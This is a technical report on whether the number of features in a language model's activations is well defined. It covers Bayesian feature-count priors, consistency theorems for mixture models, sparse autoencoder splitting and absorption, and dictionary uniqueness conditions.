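| 1 thousand | 150 | 1,388 |
| 1 million | 288 | 45,095 |
| 1 billion | 426 | 1.43 million |
| 1 trillion | 564 | 45.1 million |

Both priors give every token 20 active features on average. After a billion tokens, the ordinary buffet adds one new feature per 50 million tokens, and the other adds one per 1,400 tokens. *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes* (2012) describes a two-parameter version that keeps c but drops σ. The number of features still grows logarithmically, but with c = 100 the expected number after a billion tokens is about 32,000.

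The ordinary Indian buffet process fits published dictionaries poorly. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 latents active on a typical token. With α = 300, the expected number of features in 10 million tokens is about 5,000, but about 11.7 million latents of the largest autoencoder fired on a sample of that size. Those latents may not be features of the model, but if even a thousandth of them were, the model would have more than twice as many features as expected under this prior.

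The choice of c and σ has the most influence on rare features, which are also the most numerous. A feature that occurs thousands of times can provide enough data to outweigh the prior, but one that occurs three times in a billion tokens provides much less evidence. Battiston and Luo address this sensitivity by putting priors on all three parameters and inferring them along with the rest. In all of these versions, the expected number of features keeps growing with more data if α is above zero and σ is zero or positive.

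### Obtaining a posterior over the count

The exact posterior is infeasible to compute, so researchers approximate it. One approach is Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one unknown at a time given the current values of all the others. Samplers for buffet models, such as the one in *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis* by Elvira, Chainais and Dobigeon (2017), broadly work as follows.

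1. Take one activation and one feature that other activations have. If m of the other N − 1 have it, the prior odds are m to N − m. Multiply these odds by the ratio of the likelihoods with and without the feature, and set the switch at random according to the result.
2. Take the features that only this activation has, and propose replacing them with a fresh set, whose size and directions are random. Accept or reject the proposal with a probability that depends on how well each set fits the activation.
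3. After going through all the activations, redraw the directions, the strengths, the noise level and α.

The second step lets the number of columns rise and fall. After discarding the early rounds, the analyst counts the features in use in each remaining round. If 300 of the 1,000 remaining rounds have 212 features, the estimated posterior probability of 212 features is 0.3.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions and adjusts the parameters to get as close as possible to the posterior. This usually requires a finite limit K on the number of atoms. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Approach to Image Super-resolution*, Polatkan, Zhou and colleagues (2012) use a finite version of the beta process and treat the switches, strengths, directions and probabilities as independent in the approximation. They argue that if K is large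 enough, the data will use fewer than K atoms, and the number used is the estimate.

Someone again has to choose a width, here the limit K. *Spatially Dependent Indian Buffet Processes* (2024) defines its process over infinitely many features but also cuts them off at K for computation. An analyst can check whether K determines the number of occupied atoms by raising it, say from 500 to 5,000. If the number stays at 200 instead of rising with K, the limit did not determine it. The independence assumption can also make the estimated range for this number misleadingly narrow, because the approximation treats overlapping atoms as unrelated.

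### Image dictionaries, factor models and language models

Most applications use these models to avoid choosing a dictionary size by trial and error. Zhou and colleagues used the beta process to learn dictionaries of small image patches, then used the dictionaries to remove noise, fill in missing pixels and reconstruct images from few measurements. Polatkan and colleagues say this method learned both the atoms and their number from the data. They extended it to super-resolution, which produces a sharp image from a blurred one. Their version learns two dictionaries, one for each resolution, that share the same switches and strengths.

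Akhtar, Shafait and Mian (2015), in *Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Classification*, used a beta process to learn dictionaries for recognising faces, objects, scenes and actions. They point out that the accuracy of earlier methods depended heavily on dictionary size, which those methods gave no principled way to set. They say the beta process infers the "correct size", and their evidence is that their classifier outperformed its competitors on five public data sets.

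This is evidence that the inferred size works well for the task, but photographs have no known number of atoms to compare it with. An occupied atom, like a live latent in a sparse autoencoder, is only a candidate feature.

Knowles and Ghahramani's sparse factor model serves a similar purpose. A factor is an unobserved quantity that influences several measured ones. Their prior lets each observation involve a different small set of factors. Zhang combined this prior with a non-linear model and tested the result on synthetic, biological and text data.

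No published work appears to fit an Indian buffet or beta-process model to the activations of a language model. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. In *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2014) observe that standard samplers evaluate the likelihood of the whole data set at every step and can converge very slowly even on ordinary problems. Polatkan and colleagues reduced 3 million image patches to 100,000 before running their Gibbs sampler. One round of sampling would involve about 820 billion switches for 50 million tokens and 16,384 atoms, the smallest case in the BeFOND experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

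Variational methods are more promising at this scale. Polatkan and colleagues also developed one that updates its estimate using a small random sample of the data at a time, as autoencoder training does, and it took a fraction of the sampler's time. So the computational obstacle can probably be overcome. It is less clear that the resulting posterior over the number of features would be right.

### Does the posterior find the true number?

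Suppose the data come from a finite number of sources. A posterior for that number is consistent if its probability concentrates on the true value as the data grow without limit. Statisticians have studied consistency mainly for mixture models, in which each observation belongs to exactly one component. Feature models differ because an observation can have several features at once.

The Dirichlet process is the buffet's counterpart for mixture models. Its concentration parameter, θ, controls how readily new clusters form. Observation n starts a new cluster with probability θ/(n − 1 + θ), and otherwise joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to that cluster's size. Biologists have used such models to count populations. For a data set of genetic samples from 216 impalas, a species with two subspecies, researchers estimated the number of populations from the posterior for the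 number of clusters.

Miller and Harrison (2013) prove in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that this procedure is not consistent when θ is fixed. If the data come from a mixture with t components, the posterior probability of t clusters does not converge to one as the amount of data grows. The result covers Gaussian components and many other families, even if the analyst has specified the shape of the components correctly. In simulations with four components, the posterior typically produced the four main clusters and a few tiny extra ones.

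Miller and Harrison trace most of the problem to the sizes of the clusters, rather than to the prior's letting their number grow without limit. With θ = 1, for example, the prior probability that all n observations share one cluster is 1/n. The probability that one particular observation is alone and all the others are together is 1/(n(n − 1)). Since any of the n observations could be the one left out, the total probability of such a split is 1/(n − 1), slightly more than 1/n. The data change this comparison little, because a single observation fits almost as well in its own cluster as in the main one. The posterior probability of a second cluster therefore does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

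The same model can still estimate the overall distribution of the data very accurately, since the extra clusters carry almost no weight. Many users delete these small clusters, but Miller and Harrison leave open whether some rule for doing so would make the count consistent. A rule with a fixed threshold would still make the count depend on the threshold.

### Misspecification

The obvious remedy is to assume a finite mixture and put a prior directly on the number of components. Nobile showed in 1994 that the posterior for this number is consistent, and Miller and Harrison recommend the approach to anyone who wants to count components. They also warn that assuming the wrong shape for the components would probably affect the estimate severely.

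Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove a formal version of this warning in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*. If the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed family, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, then the posterior probability of any given finite number of components goes to zero as the amount of data grows. The family must also satisfy some regularity conditions, which Gaussians do.

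The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. Second, for any fixed k, mixtures with at most k components cannot come arbitrarily close to the true distribution, because otherwise it would itself be such a mixture. So as the data grow, they rule out one component, then two, then three, without end. The size of the error affects only how quickly this happens.

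In one simulation, Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two Gaussians, the posterior concentrated on the right number of components, but the inferred number kept rising as the sample grew if the data came from one or two Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two Gaussians.

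The same thing happened with real data. Cai and colleagues analysed gene activity in 3,008 cells from mouse brains. With 100 cells, the posterior matched the accepted number of cell types, but with more cells it moved to higher numbers. The posterior could look concentrated at any one sample size, so an analyst with a single data set would have had no sign that the answer depended on the number of cells.

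Setting an upper limit on the number of components does not help, because the posterior then typically concentrates at that limit and the analyst gets back the number they chose. Anyone running a truncated beta process on activations would need to check for this failure.

### Three replies

*The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) puts a prior on the number of features, K, as mixture models can do for the number of components. K follows a Poisson distribution with mean γ, each feature has a random probability of use, and the switches are drawn as before. As observations accumulate, the expected number of features in use rises towards a limit of γ.

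Ohn compared this convergent prior with the two-parameter buffet on data simulated from four factors. The number of measured variables, which correspond to customers in this model, ranged from 50 to 300, but only 10 depended on the factors. As variables were added, the two-parameter buffet overestimated the number of factors by more and more, while the convergent prior's estimate stayed close to four.

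The comparison does not isolate the effect of growth, because the two priors also differed in level. With Ohn's settings, the expected number of factors before seeing any data was about 18 to 34 under the ordinary buffet and at most one under the convergent version. Ohn does not prove consistency. The simulated data matched the assumed factor model, so the experiment does not test the problem that Cai and colleagues identified. For a language model, choosing γ would be a strong assumption, since a Poisson distribution with mean 100,000 has a standard deviation of only about 316.

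Another reply is to keep the infinite model but infer its concentration parameter, as most users do. Miller and Harrison conjectured that the count could still be inconsistent. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that it is consistent for some mixtures. Their main theorem requires components with bounded ranges, such as uniform distributions, that are far enough apart not to overlap. For the same data, the count is inconsistent if the concentration parameter is fixed.

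This happens because the concentration parameter adapts to the data. If the number of clusters stays finite as the data grow, the inferred concentration shrinks towards zero, making each additional cluster less and less probable. Ascolani and colleagues include one misspecified case, where they fit a Gaussian mixture to data points that all have the same value, and the posterior correctly concentrates on one cluster. Real data are a much harder test, and features in superposition don't come close to meeting the separation condition because they overlap.

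The buffet has a similar mechanism. If α has a Gamma prior with parameters a and b, its posterior mean, given K features in use, is (a + K)/(b + H_N). With K fixed, this also goes to zero as N grows, but only as fast as 1/ln N. In the ordinary buffet, α both controls how quickly new features appear and equals the expected number of active features per observation. With 1,000 features and a billion tokens, the estimate of α would be about 47 even if 200 features were active on every token. The two-parameter and three-parameter versions only partly solve this problem.

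The remaining reply is to accept that the model is wrong. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior (2019) favors parameters likely to have produced data within some small distance of the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data. A common approximation raises the likelihood to the power r/(r + N), where N is the number of observations and the analyst sets r according to how far they trust the model. A billion observations then carry about as much weight as r observations would, so tiny discrepancies can no longer accumulate until the model adds components to fit them.

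This can stop the count from diverging, but the count then depends on r. In the earlier example of colours and shapes, any r below about 16,500 would permanently preserve the preference for six atoms over nine, and a much larger r would reverse it. That is reasonable if the number of features is relative to a permitted error, since r makes that error explicit, but the number still depends on the analyst. Cai and colleagues note that the connection between such robust methods and their own theorem still needs work.

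### What is known for features

These theorems do not automatically apply to feature models. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends Miller and Harrison's result to more priors and separates its two conditions. One concerns only the prior over ways of dividing the observations into clusters, and the other concerns the data and how well a single cluster fits them. A table of features does not divide observations into clusters, so both conditions would need new versions.

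The closest result for the buffet process comes from Elvira and colleagues, who model each observation as a sparse combination of perpendicular directions plus Gaussian noise, with a buffet prior on which directions each observation uses. They prove that when α is fixed, the posterior probability of any number of directions below the dimension of the data does not converge to one, and the posterior probability of using every available dimension does not go to zero. Even when the data are pure noise, the posterior probability of zero directions goes to zero.

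When they inferred α instead, the estimate appeared consistent in their experiments, but they have no proof that it is. They therefore offer a standard statistical test as a separate check. If the model has found all the real directions, whatever remains should be noise with no preferred direction, which the test can check. The number of real directions is then the smallest number for which the remainder passes.

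Elvira and colleagues expect the first part of their theorem to hold for a wider range of models. But their own model cannot describe superposition, because it allows only perpendicular directions. It estimates the dimension of the space that the data occupy, which would be five for the coloured shapes.

A rough calculation suggests how large the error from a fixed α might be in a more general feature model. In the ordinary buffet, the expected number of features that exactly m of N observations have is α/m, so with α = 20 we expect 20 features that occur only once, at any sample size. Suppose the current dictionary is already correct. The posterior odds that one observation has an additional feature of its own are about α/N times a likelihood ratio, and that ratio averages exactly one over data from the correct model. Summing over all N observations gives about 20 spurious features that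 occur only once, along with some that occur a few times. The exact count would be wrong, but the error would hardly matter for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms.

Misspecification is the more serious problem. Cai and colleagues prove divergence only for mixtures, but half of their argument also applies to features. A spike-and-slab model with K atoms is a mixture of at most 2ᴷ Gaussians, one for each pattern of atoms switched on or off. If the true distribution of activations is not a finite mixture of Gaussians, no fixed number of atoms can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

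The other half requires that a model with enough atoms can come as close to the truth as one likes. This may fail when the real features depend on one another, because the model's switches are independent. The posterior would then move towards the best available approximation, which might need ever more atoms or only a finite number. A finite answer could still be wrong, as when the independence assumption made nine atoms beat six. No theorem seems to settle which of these would happen for an overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than dimensions.

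An analyst could test for misspecification by fitting the same model to nested samples of, say, one, ten and a hundred million tokens. The number of features in use should rise somewhat even if the model is well specified, because larger samples contain rarer features. The analyst would therefore count only features above a stated frequency, such as one token in 10,000. If that count also kept rising, the additional atoms would more probably be compensating for the model's poor fit than capturing newly discovered features.

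## What happens to features as dictionaries grow

In the Bayesian models, the number of features in use rose with the amount of data. With a sparse autoencoder, the analyst can increase the number of latents without adding data, by training a wider dictionary. How much we learn about the language model from the wider dictionary depends on the extra latents. Some capture information that the smaller dictionary missed, and others describe the same activations in a different way.

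### Four effects of greater width

The best-known effect is splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a 512-latent dictionary that had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One fired on letters in base64 text, another on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary ASCII characters.

A wider dictionary can also have latents for things that the smaller one lacked altogether. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, compares dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 entries. The larger dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller one fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity to the "make sure" latent is only 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and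 0 means perpendicular. When the phrase occurs, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rises by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29.

In absorption, a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a narrower latent fires on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent for Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

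The fourth effect is composition, where one latent represents two or more features that can also occur separately. For example, the nine-atom dictionary of coloured shapes uses a single "blue square" atom instead of one for blue and one for square together.

Splitting raises the feature count by turning one latent into several. Composition can multiply the count, because there may be far more combinations than parts. Absorption may leave the count the same and change only what the latents mean.

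### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues measured the effect of width using eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, all trained on the same text with the same penalty.

| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
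| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

A method called stitching takes a latent from a larger dictionary and adds it to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already reconstructed that part of the activation, and the stitched version now includes it twice.

There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sort latents by their cosine similarity to the closest latent in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, they call a latent novel if this similarity is at most 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it is higher. In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents were novel. Bussmann and Leask report what happened when they added each latent on its own:

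| Effect on the error | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced the error by almost 10%, about half the improvement from switching to the larger dictionary. Bussmann and Leask estimated that about 35% of latents were novel overall. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, only 6% of latents lacked a counterpart.

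Reconstruction latents are useful mainly as replacements. Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in the smaller dictionary with their closest counterparts from the larger one. Most swaps reduced the number of active latents but slightly increased the error. Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which is what composition would produce.

The dividing line is only approximate. Bussmann and Leask call 0.7 "somewhat arbitrary", and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. A threshold of 0.7 can also misclassify a compound of old latents as novel. A latent that is the sum of k equally strong, perpendicular latents has a cosine similarity of 1/√k to each of them, which is 0.71 for two latents and 0.58 for three, so a compound of three falls below the threshold.

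### Taking latents apart

To test for compounds directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To check this more broadly, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing.

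The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Chance overlap would explain far less, since the best four of 2,304 random directions capture only about 5% of a random vector with 768 entries. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent dictionary. So the latents in wide dictionaries seem to be built from shared parts that have their own latents in narrower dictionaries.

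Some latents that can be decomposed may still be single units rather than compounds. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be specific to each latent. A model could also have a single unit for Einstein whose direction partly aligns with the directions for science and Germany, because text about Einstein often calls for predictions similar to those for text about these topics. Decomposing the Einstein direction therefore doesn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

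Leask and colleagues tested the idea that a large enough dictionary would list the true features. Their results count heavily against it for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The small dictionaries are incomplete. Widening the dictionary fixes this but creates another problem, because the latents in the 49,152-latent dictionary appear not to be atomic.

A canonical set could still exist. The right list might include "make sure" from a wide dictionary and "scientist" from a narrow one, in which case no single width would produce it. The failure of autoencoders to find such a list is also only weak evidence against its existence. In several of the experiments below, researchers generated the data from features they had chosen, and autoencoders still learned a different list.

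### Why the penalty favours narrower latents

A small calculation shows how absorption can lower the loss. Suppose a language model represents dogs with a unit vector a and adds a perpendicular unit vector b for labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so b never occurs without a, and the activation for a labrador is a + b. A dictionary with the atoms a and b reconstructs this activation with a coefficient of 1 on each, for a total L1 penalty of 2.

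Now tilt the labrador atom towards a by an angle t. The two atoms can still rebuild a + b exactly, with these strengths:

labrador atom: 1/cos t

dog atom: 1 − tan t

The two atoms' strengths sum to 1 + (1 − sin t)/cos t, which falls steadily from 2 with no tilt to √2, or about 1.41, at 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, the labrador atom points along a + b and the dog atom has a strength of zero for labradors, so it fires only for other dogs. The reconstruction is perfect at every angle in this range, so no part of the loss increases as the atom tilts.

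If b sometimes occurred alone, the tilted atom would add some of a where there was none, and the dog atom could not cancel it because strengths cannot be negative. With a small penalty, this error would keep the tilt small.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives a general condition for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. For two latents at an angle θ, let z be the strength of the first and m its average strength. On every input where the second latent is off, calculate

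r = (z − m)/m

In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of r. If the two latents fire independently and the first is silent at least half the time, r ranges from −1 to at least 1, so θ can be any angle. But the labrador latent never fires without the dog latent, so r is always −1 and cos θ must be 1. A child latent that never fires without its parent can therefore remain alongside it only if the two point in the same direction, which makes them useless as separate latents.

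Splitting and absorption both remove the conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive. In splitting, each breed gets its own latent and the general dog latent disappears. Absorption amounts to splitting in which the general latent remains for dogs of all the breeds that don't have their own.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and it applies to ideal dictionary learning, which isn't restricted by an encoder. An ordinary autoencoder for GPT-2 Small still satisfied it on text like its training data, with no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent fired on French loan words in English text, but in French text it fired very widely, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired. This made the two latents parent and child on French text, so training on French would probably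 have produced different latents from the same language model.

### One atom per ray

The same paper also analyzes the case of unlimited width. Suppose an activation uses two atoms with strengths 1.2 and 0.9. If they are perpendicular, their sum has length 1.5. A new atom in the direction of that sum can rebuild the activation with a strength of 1.5 instead of a total of 2.1. By the triangle inequality, one such atom needs less total strength than any combination of atoms with different directions.

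If there is no penalty for adding latents, it is optimal to give each activation its own atom. Activations can share an atom only if they lie on the same ray from the autoencoder's constant vector.

A condition on the penalty determines when extra atoms stop helping. The paper writes the penalty as 2λ times the sum of the strengths. Take an activation that the dictionary rebuilds with an error of length e, and add an atom in the direction of that error with a small strength s. The squared error falls by about 2se, while the penalty rises by 2λs. The atom is worth adding only if e is greater than λ. No further atom can reduce the loss once

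‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖ ≤ λ for every activation i

(With the penalty written as λ times the sum of the strengths, as earlier in this report, the limit is λ/2.)

This leaves little room for activations to share atoms. The L1 penalty reduces the strength of an active atom until the error along its direction is λ, even when the atom points exactly at the activation. Any additional error perpendicular to that direction breaks the condition. Only activations within λ of the constant vector need no atom, so a larger λ exempts more of them. Every other ray still needs an atom, so for varied data the process ends naturally only when every such ray in the data has one.

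The coloured shapes at fixed strengths lie on nine rays, so the dictionary stops growing at nine atoms. If colour and shape vary in strength independently, each new proportion of blue to square lies on a new ray. This variation made six atoms the better explanation at any sample size in the spike-and-slab model, but under an L1 penalty with unlimited width it makes the number of atoms grow with the number of examples.

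Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent in the dictionary with 768 latents and separate latents for individual days in the one with 49,152. The number of weekday latents could stay at seven in wider dictionaries, but if the activation for "Monday" differs between a news report and a diary, a separate latent for each would lower the penalty.

The number of features that trained autoencoders find can level off well below the theoretical limit. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. They counted the latents in a way that gives little weight to rarely used ones. The count levelled off with an L1 coefficient of at least 0.1, though at 10 the penalty suppressed the latents altogether. At 0.01 the count kept growing. Bereska and colleagues take the plateau as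 a sign of structure in the network itself and attribute the continued growth to splitting. But the network had learned only three simple parity tasks, and the plateau appeared only with a suitable penalty.

### Absorption in trained dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption on artificial data, with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 represented the sum of both features. The autoencoder had the correct number of latents in both cases, so a correct count does not guarantee that each latent matches a feature.

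The language model experiments used the first letters of words, because anyone can check where a "starts with S" latent should fire. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, to find the direction in which the model stores this information.

The main S latent did not fire on the word "short". The latent for "short" had about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity to the probe direction, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent does when active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from this latent, switching it off had no significant effect, so it had been carrying the information about the first letter.

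"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and a few for small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption became more common as dictionaries got wider and as fewer latents were active. The paper's measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. It covers only features for a word's first letter, and in Gemma-2-2B it works only up to layer 17, because by later layers the model has moved the information to another token.

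An analyst might still record "starts with S" as one feature with one latent, but to predict when the model has this information, they would also need the latents for "short" and every other exception. An audit that relied on a single latent to detect deception could miss cases in the same way.

### When too few latents are active

The choice of L0 can also distort the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, and gave their autoencoders the correct width of 50. With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder recovered the features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent mixed features.

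The mixtures come from correlations. If two features often occur together but the autoencoder can use only one latent, it reduces the error by including part of the second feature in the latent for the first. If they rarely occur together, it includes a negative part of the second feature. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved the dictionary away from the correct one.

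At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, and the true features, limited to the same number of active latents, had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compared the two dictionaries by their error at a given L0, as is usual, would reject the correct one.

To find a suitable L0 for language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly latents align with arbitrary activations. Most latents should be irrelevant to any one token, so widespread alignment suggests that latents are mixing features. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the best L0 by this measure was around 200. Latents were also most accurate at about that L0 when tested on more than 100 classification tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

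This complicates the stitching results. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries had an L0 of 35 to 44, and nobody has established the right L0 for that layer. Some of their compound latents may come from an L0 that is too low rather than a dictionary that is too wide. There may also be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 in Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to become purer while others seemed to become more mixed.

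### Matryoshka dictionaries

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. Their main version for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and the full set. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

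The early latents therefore cannot leave gaps for later ones to fill. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". At 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had the specific ones.

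The table compares Matryoshka dictionaries with ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The first three rows are for an L0 of 40. The last row comes from a separate pair of dictionaries with 36,864 latents each.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |
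| Variance of directions explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, though reconstruction was slightly worse and training took around 50% longer. Much of the absorption in ordinary dictionaries is therefore avoidable and does not reflect how the language model organises information. The effect on composition was smaller, and a meta-SAE still explained 42% of the variance.

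Matryoshka training does not determine how many features a model represents, because the analyst still chooses the total width and now also chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries. These sizes affect the results, since using three nested dictionaries instead of five improved reconstruction but worsened absorption. On models that play chess and Othello, where researchers can list many of the relevant board features in advance, Matryoshka dictionaries did no better than the others.

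### Discovery and redescription

A Bayesian feature count and a dictionary grow for similar reasons. Some of the growth is discovery, because more text contains rarer features and a wider dictionary has room for features that were previously too rare to be worth a latent. The rest of the growth redescribes what was already found. In Cai and colleagues' mixture models, extra components compensated for a wrong assumption about the shape of the data. In an autoencoder, extra latents reduce the sparsity penalty.

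Unlike a Bayesian comparison, an autoencoder's loss does not penalize larger dictionaries. Redescription can therefore continue as dictionaries grow, even if the activations really are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions.

In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, about 41% of the larger dictionary's latents were novel and reduced the error, which makes them the best candidates for discoveries. Another 39% resembled old latents and increased the error, so they were mostly redescriptions. The evidence was mixed for the remaining 20%. The 41% figure probably overstates the share of discoveries, because a compound of three or more old latents can look novel. Such a compound can also reduce the error without adding anything new, since the L1 penalty makes the smaller dictionary understate the strength of its latents.

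Splitting may or may not reveal something about the model. The base64 latents for letters and digits raise the probability of almost the same next tokens, but the digit latent makes another digit less likely. This is because the tokeniser would usually have merged two adjacent digits into one token. That split reveals a distinction the model uses in its predictions. A "blue square" latent does not reveal such a distinction if the model handles colour and shape separately.

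At large widths, average error can't show whether new latents capture real features or redescribe ones already found. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the error by 0.50, while the last doubling added 49,152 latents and reduced it by 0.07, so each new latent contributed roughly 450 times less on average. Redescription would produce this pattern, but so would the discovery of real features that occur very rarely. A better test, which Bussmann and Leask applied to "make sure", compares the errors on the tokens where the new latent fires.

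They also tried removing the duplicates. Starting with the 768-latent dictionary, they went through the wider ones in order and added each latent whose cosine similarity to every latent already on the list was below 0.7. The list had 1,425 latents after the second dictionary and about 40,000 after the seventh, out of 97,536 in all seven dictionaries. From the first dictionary to the seventh, dictionary width grew 64-fold and the list grew about 52-fold, with no sign of levelling off.

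## Conditions under which the dictionary is unique

Bussmann and Leask's merged list grew with every wider dictionary, but the activations may still determine a single dictionary that the autoencoders failed to find. Mathematicians have proved that sparse data have only one dictionary under certain conditions, and these theorems are the strongest argument for a definite number of features.

### Sparsity, independence and variety

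Suppose that every activation equals Az exactly, where A is a dictionary of m atoms and z has at most k nonzero entries. Two changes to A make no real difference: renumbering the atoms, and lengthening an atom while shrinking its strengths to match. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that no other dictionary of m atoms can reproduce the data with at most k active if two further conditions hold:

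- Any 2k atoms of A are linearly independent. This is the spark condition, and it means that two different codes with at most k active atoms never produce the same activation.
- The data include enough examples of every set of k atoms, in varied proportions.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies the spark condition. For activations with 4,096 entries, this allows up to 2,048 atoms to be active at once.

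Variety is harder to achieve, although Garfinkle and Hillar's result does not need every set of k atoms to occur. It holds if each atom occurs in the same number of sets and the sets containing it have no other atom in common. The coloured shapes meet this condition even though red and blue never occur together. For example, blue occurs with circle, square and triangle, and those three pairs share only blue.

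The coloured shapes also show how the proof works. If colour and shape vary in strength independently, we can collect 16 blue squares, no two with the same proportion of blue to square. A rival dictionary with six atoms has only 15 pairs of atoms, so it must use the same pair for at least two of the blue squares. Those two examples span the plane of all blue squares, so the rival's pair must span it too. The same holds for the other eight combinations, given 16 similarly varied examples of each. By the earlier count of planes, six atoms can cover all nine planes only if they are the three colours and the three shapes, so these 144 activations are enough to fix the dictionary.

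The first step of the argument fails if the strengths never vary. They did not vary in the original example, so a dictionary of nine atoms was a viable alternative to one of six.

For dictionaries of realistic size, the theorems assume far more data than anyone could collect. One of Hillar and Sommer's results assumes k + 1 random examples of every set of k atoms. With 16,384 atoms and 50 active, that comes to about 10¹⁴⁸ activations. That many are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and in Garfinkle and Hillar's small simulations a fraction of the theoretical number was usually enough.

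Hillar and Sommer fix both m and k in advance, so their theorem cannot be used to find m. Garfinkle and Hillar fix only k and allow noise. They prove that any rival dictionary that reproduces every activation closely enough has at least m atoms. If each true atom occurs in r of the sets and the rival has s surplus atoms, the rival contains at least m − (r − 1)s of the true atoms, up to an error proportional to the noise. With m = 16,384 and r = 50, each surplus atom lowers this minimum by 49, so the theorem guarantees none once the rival has 335 surplus atoms.

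### Rivals with more active atoms

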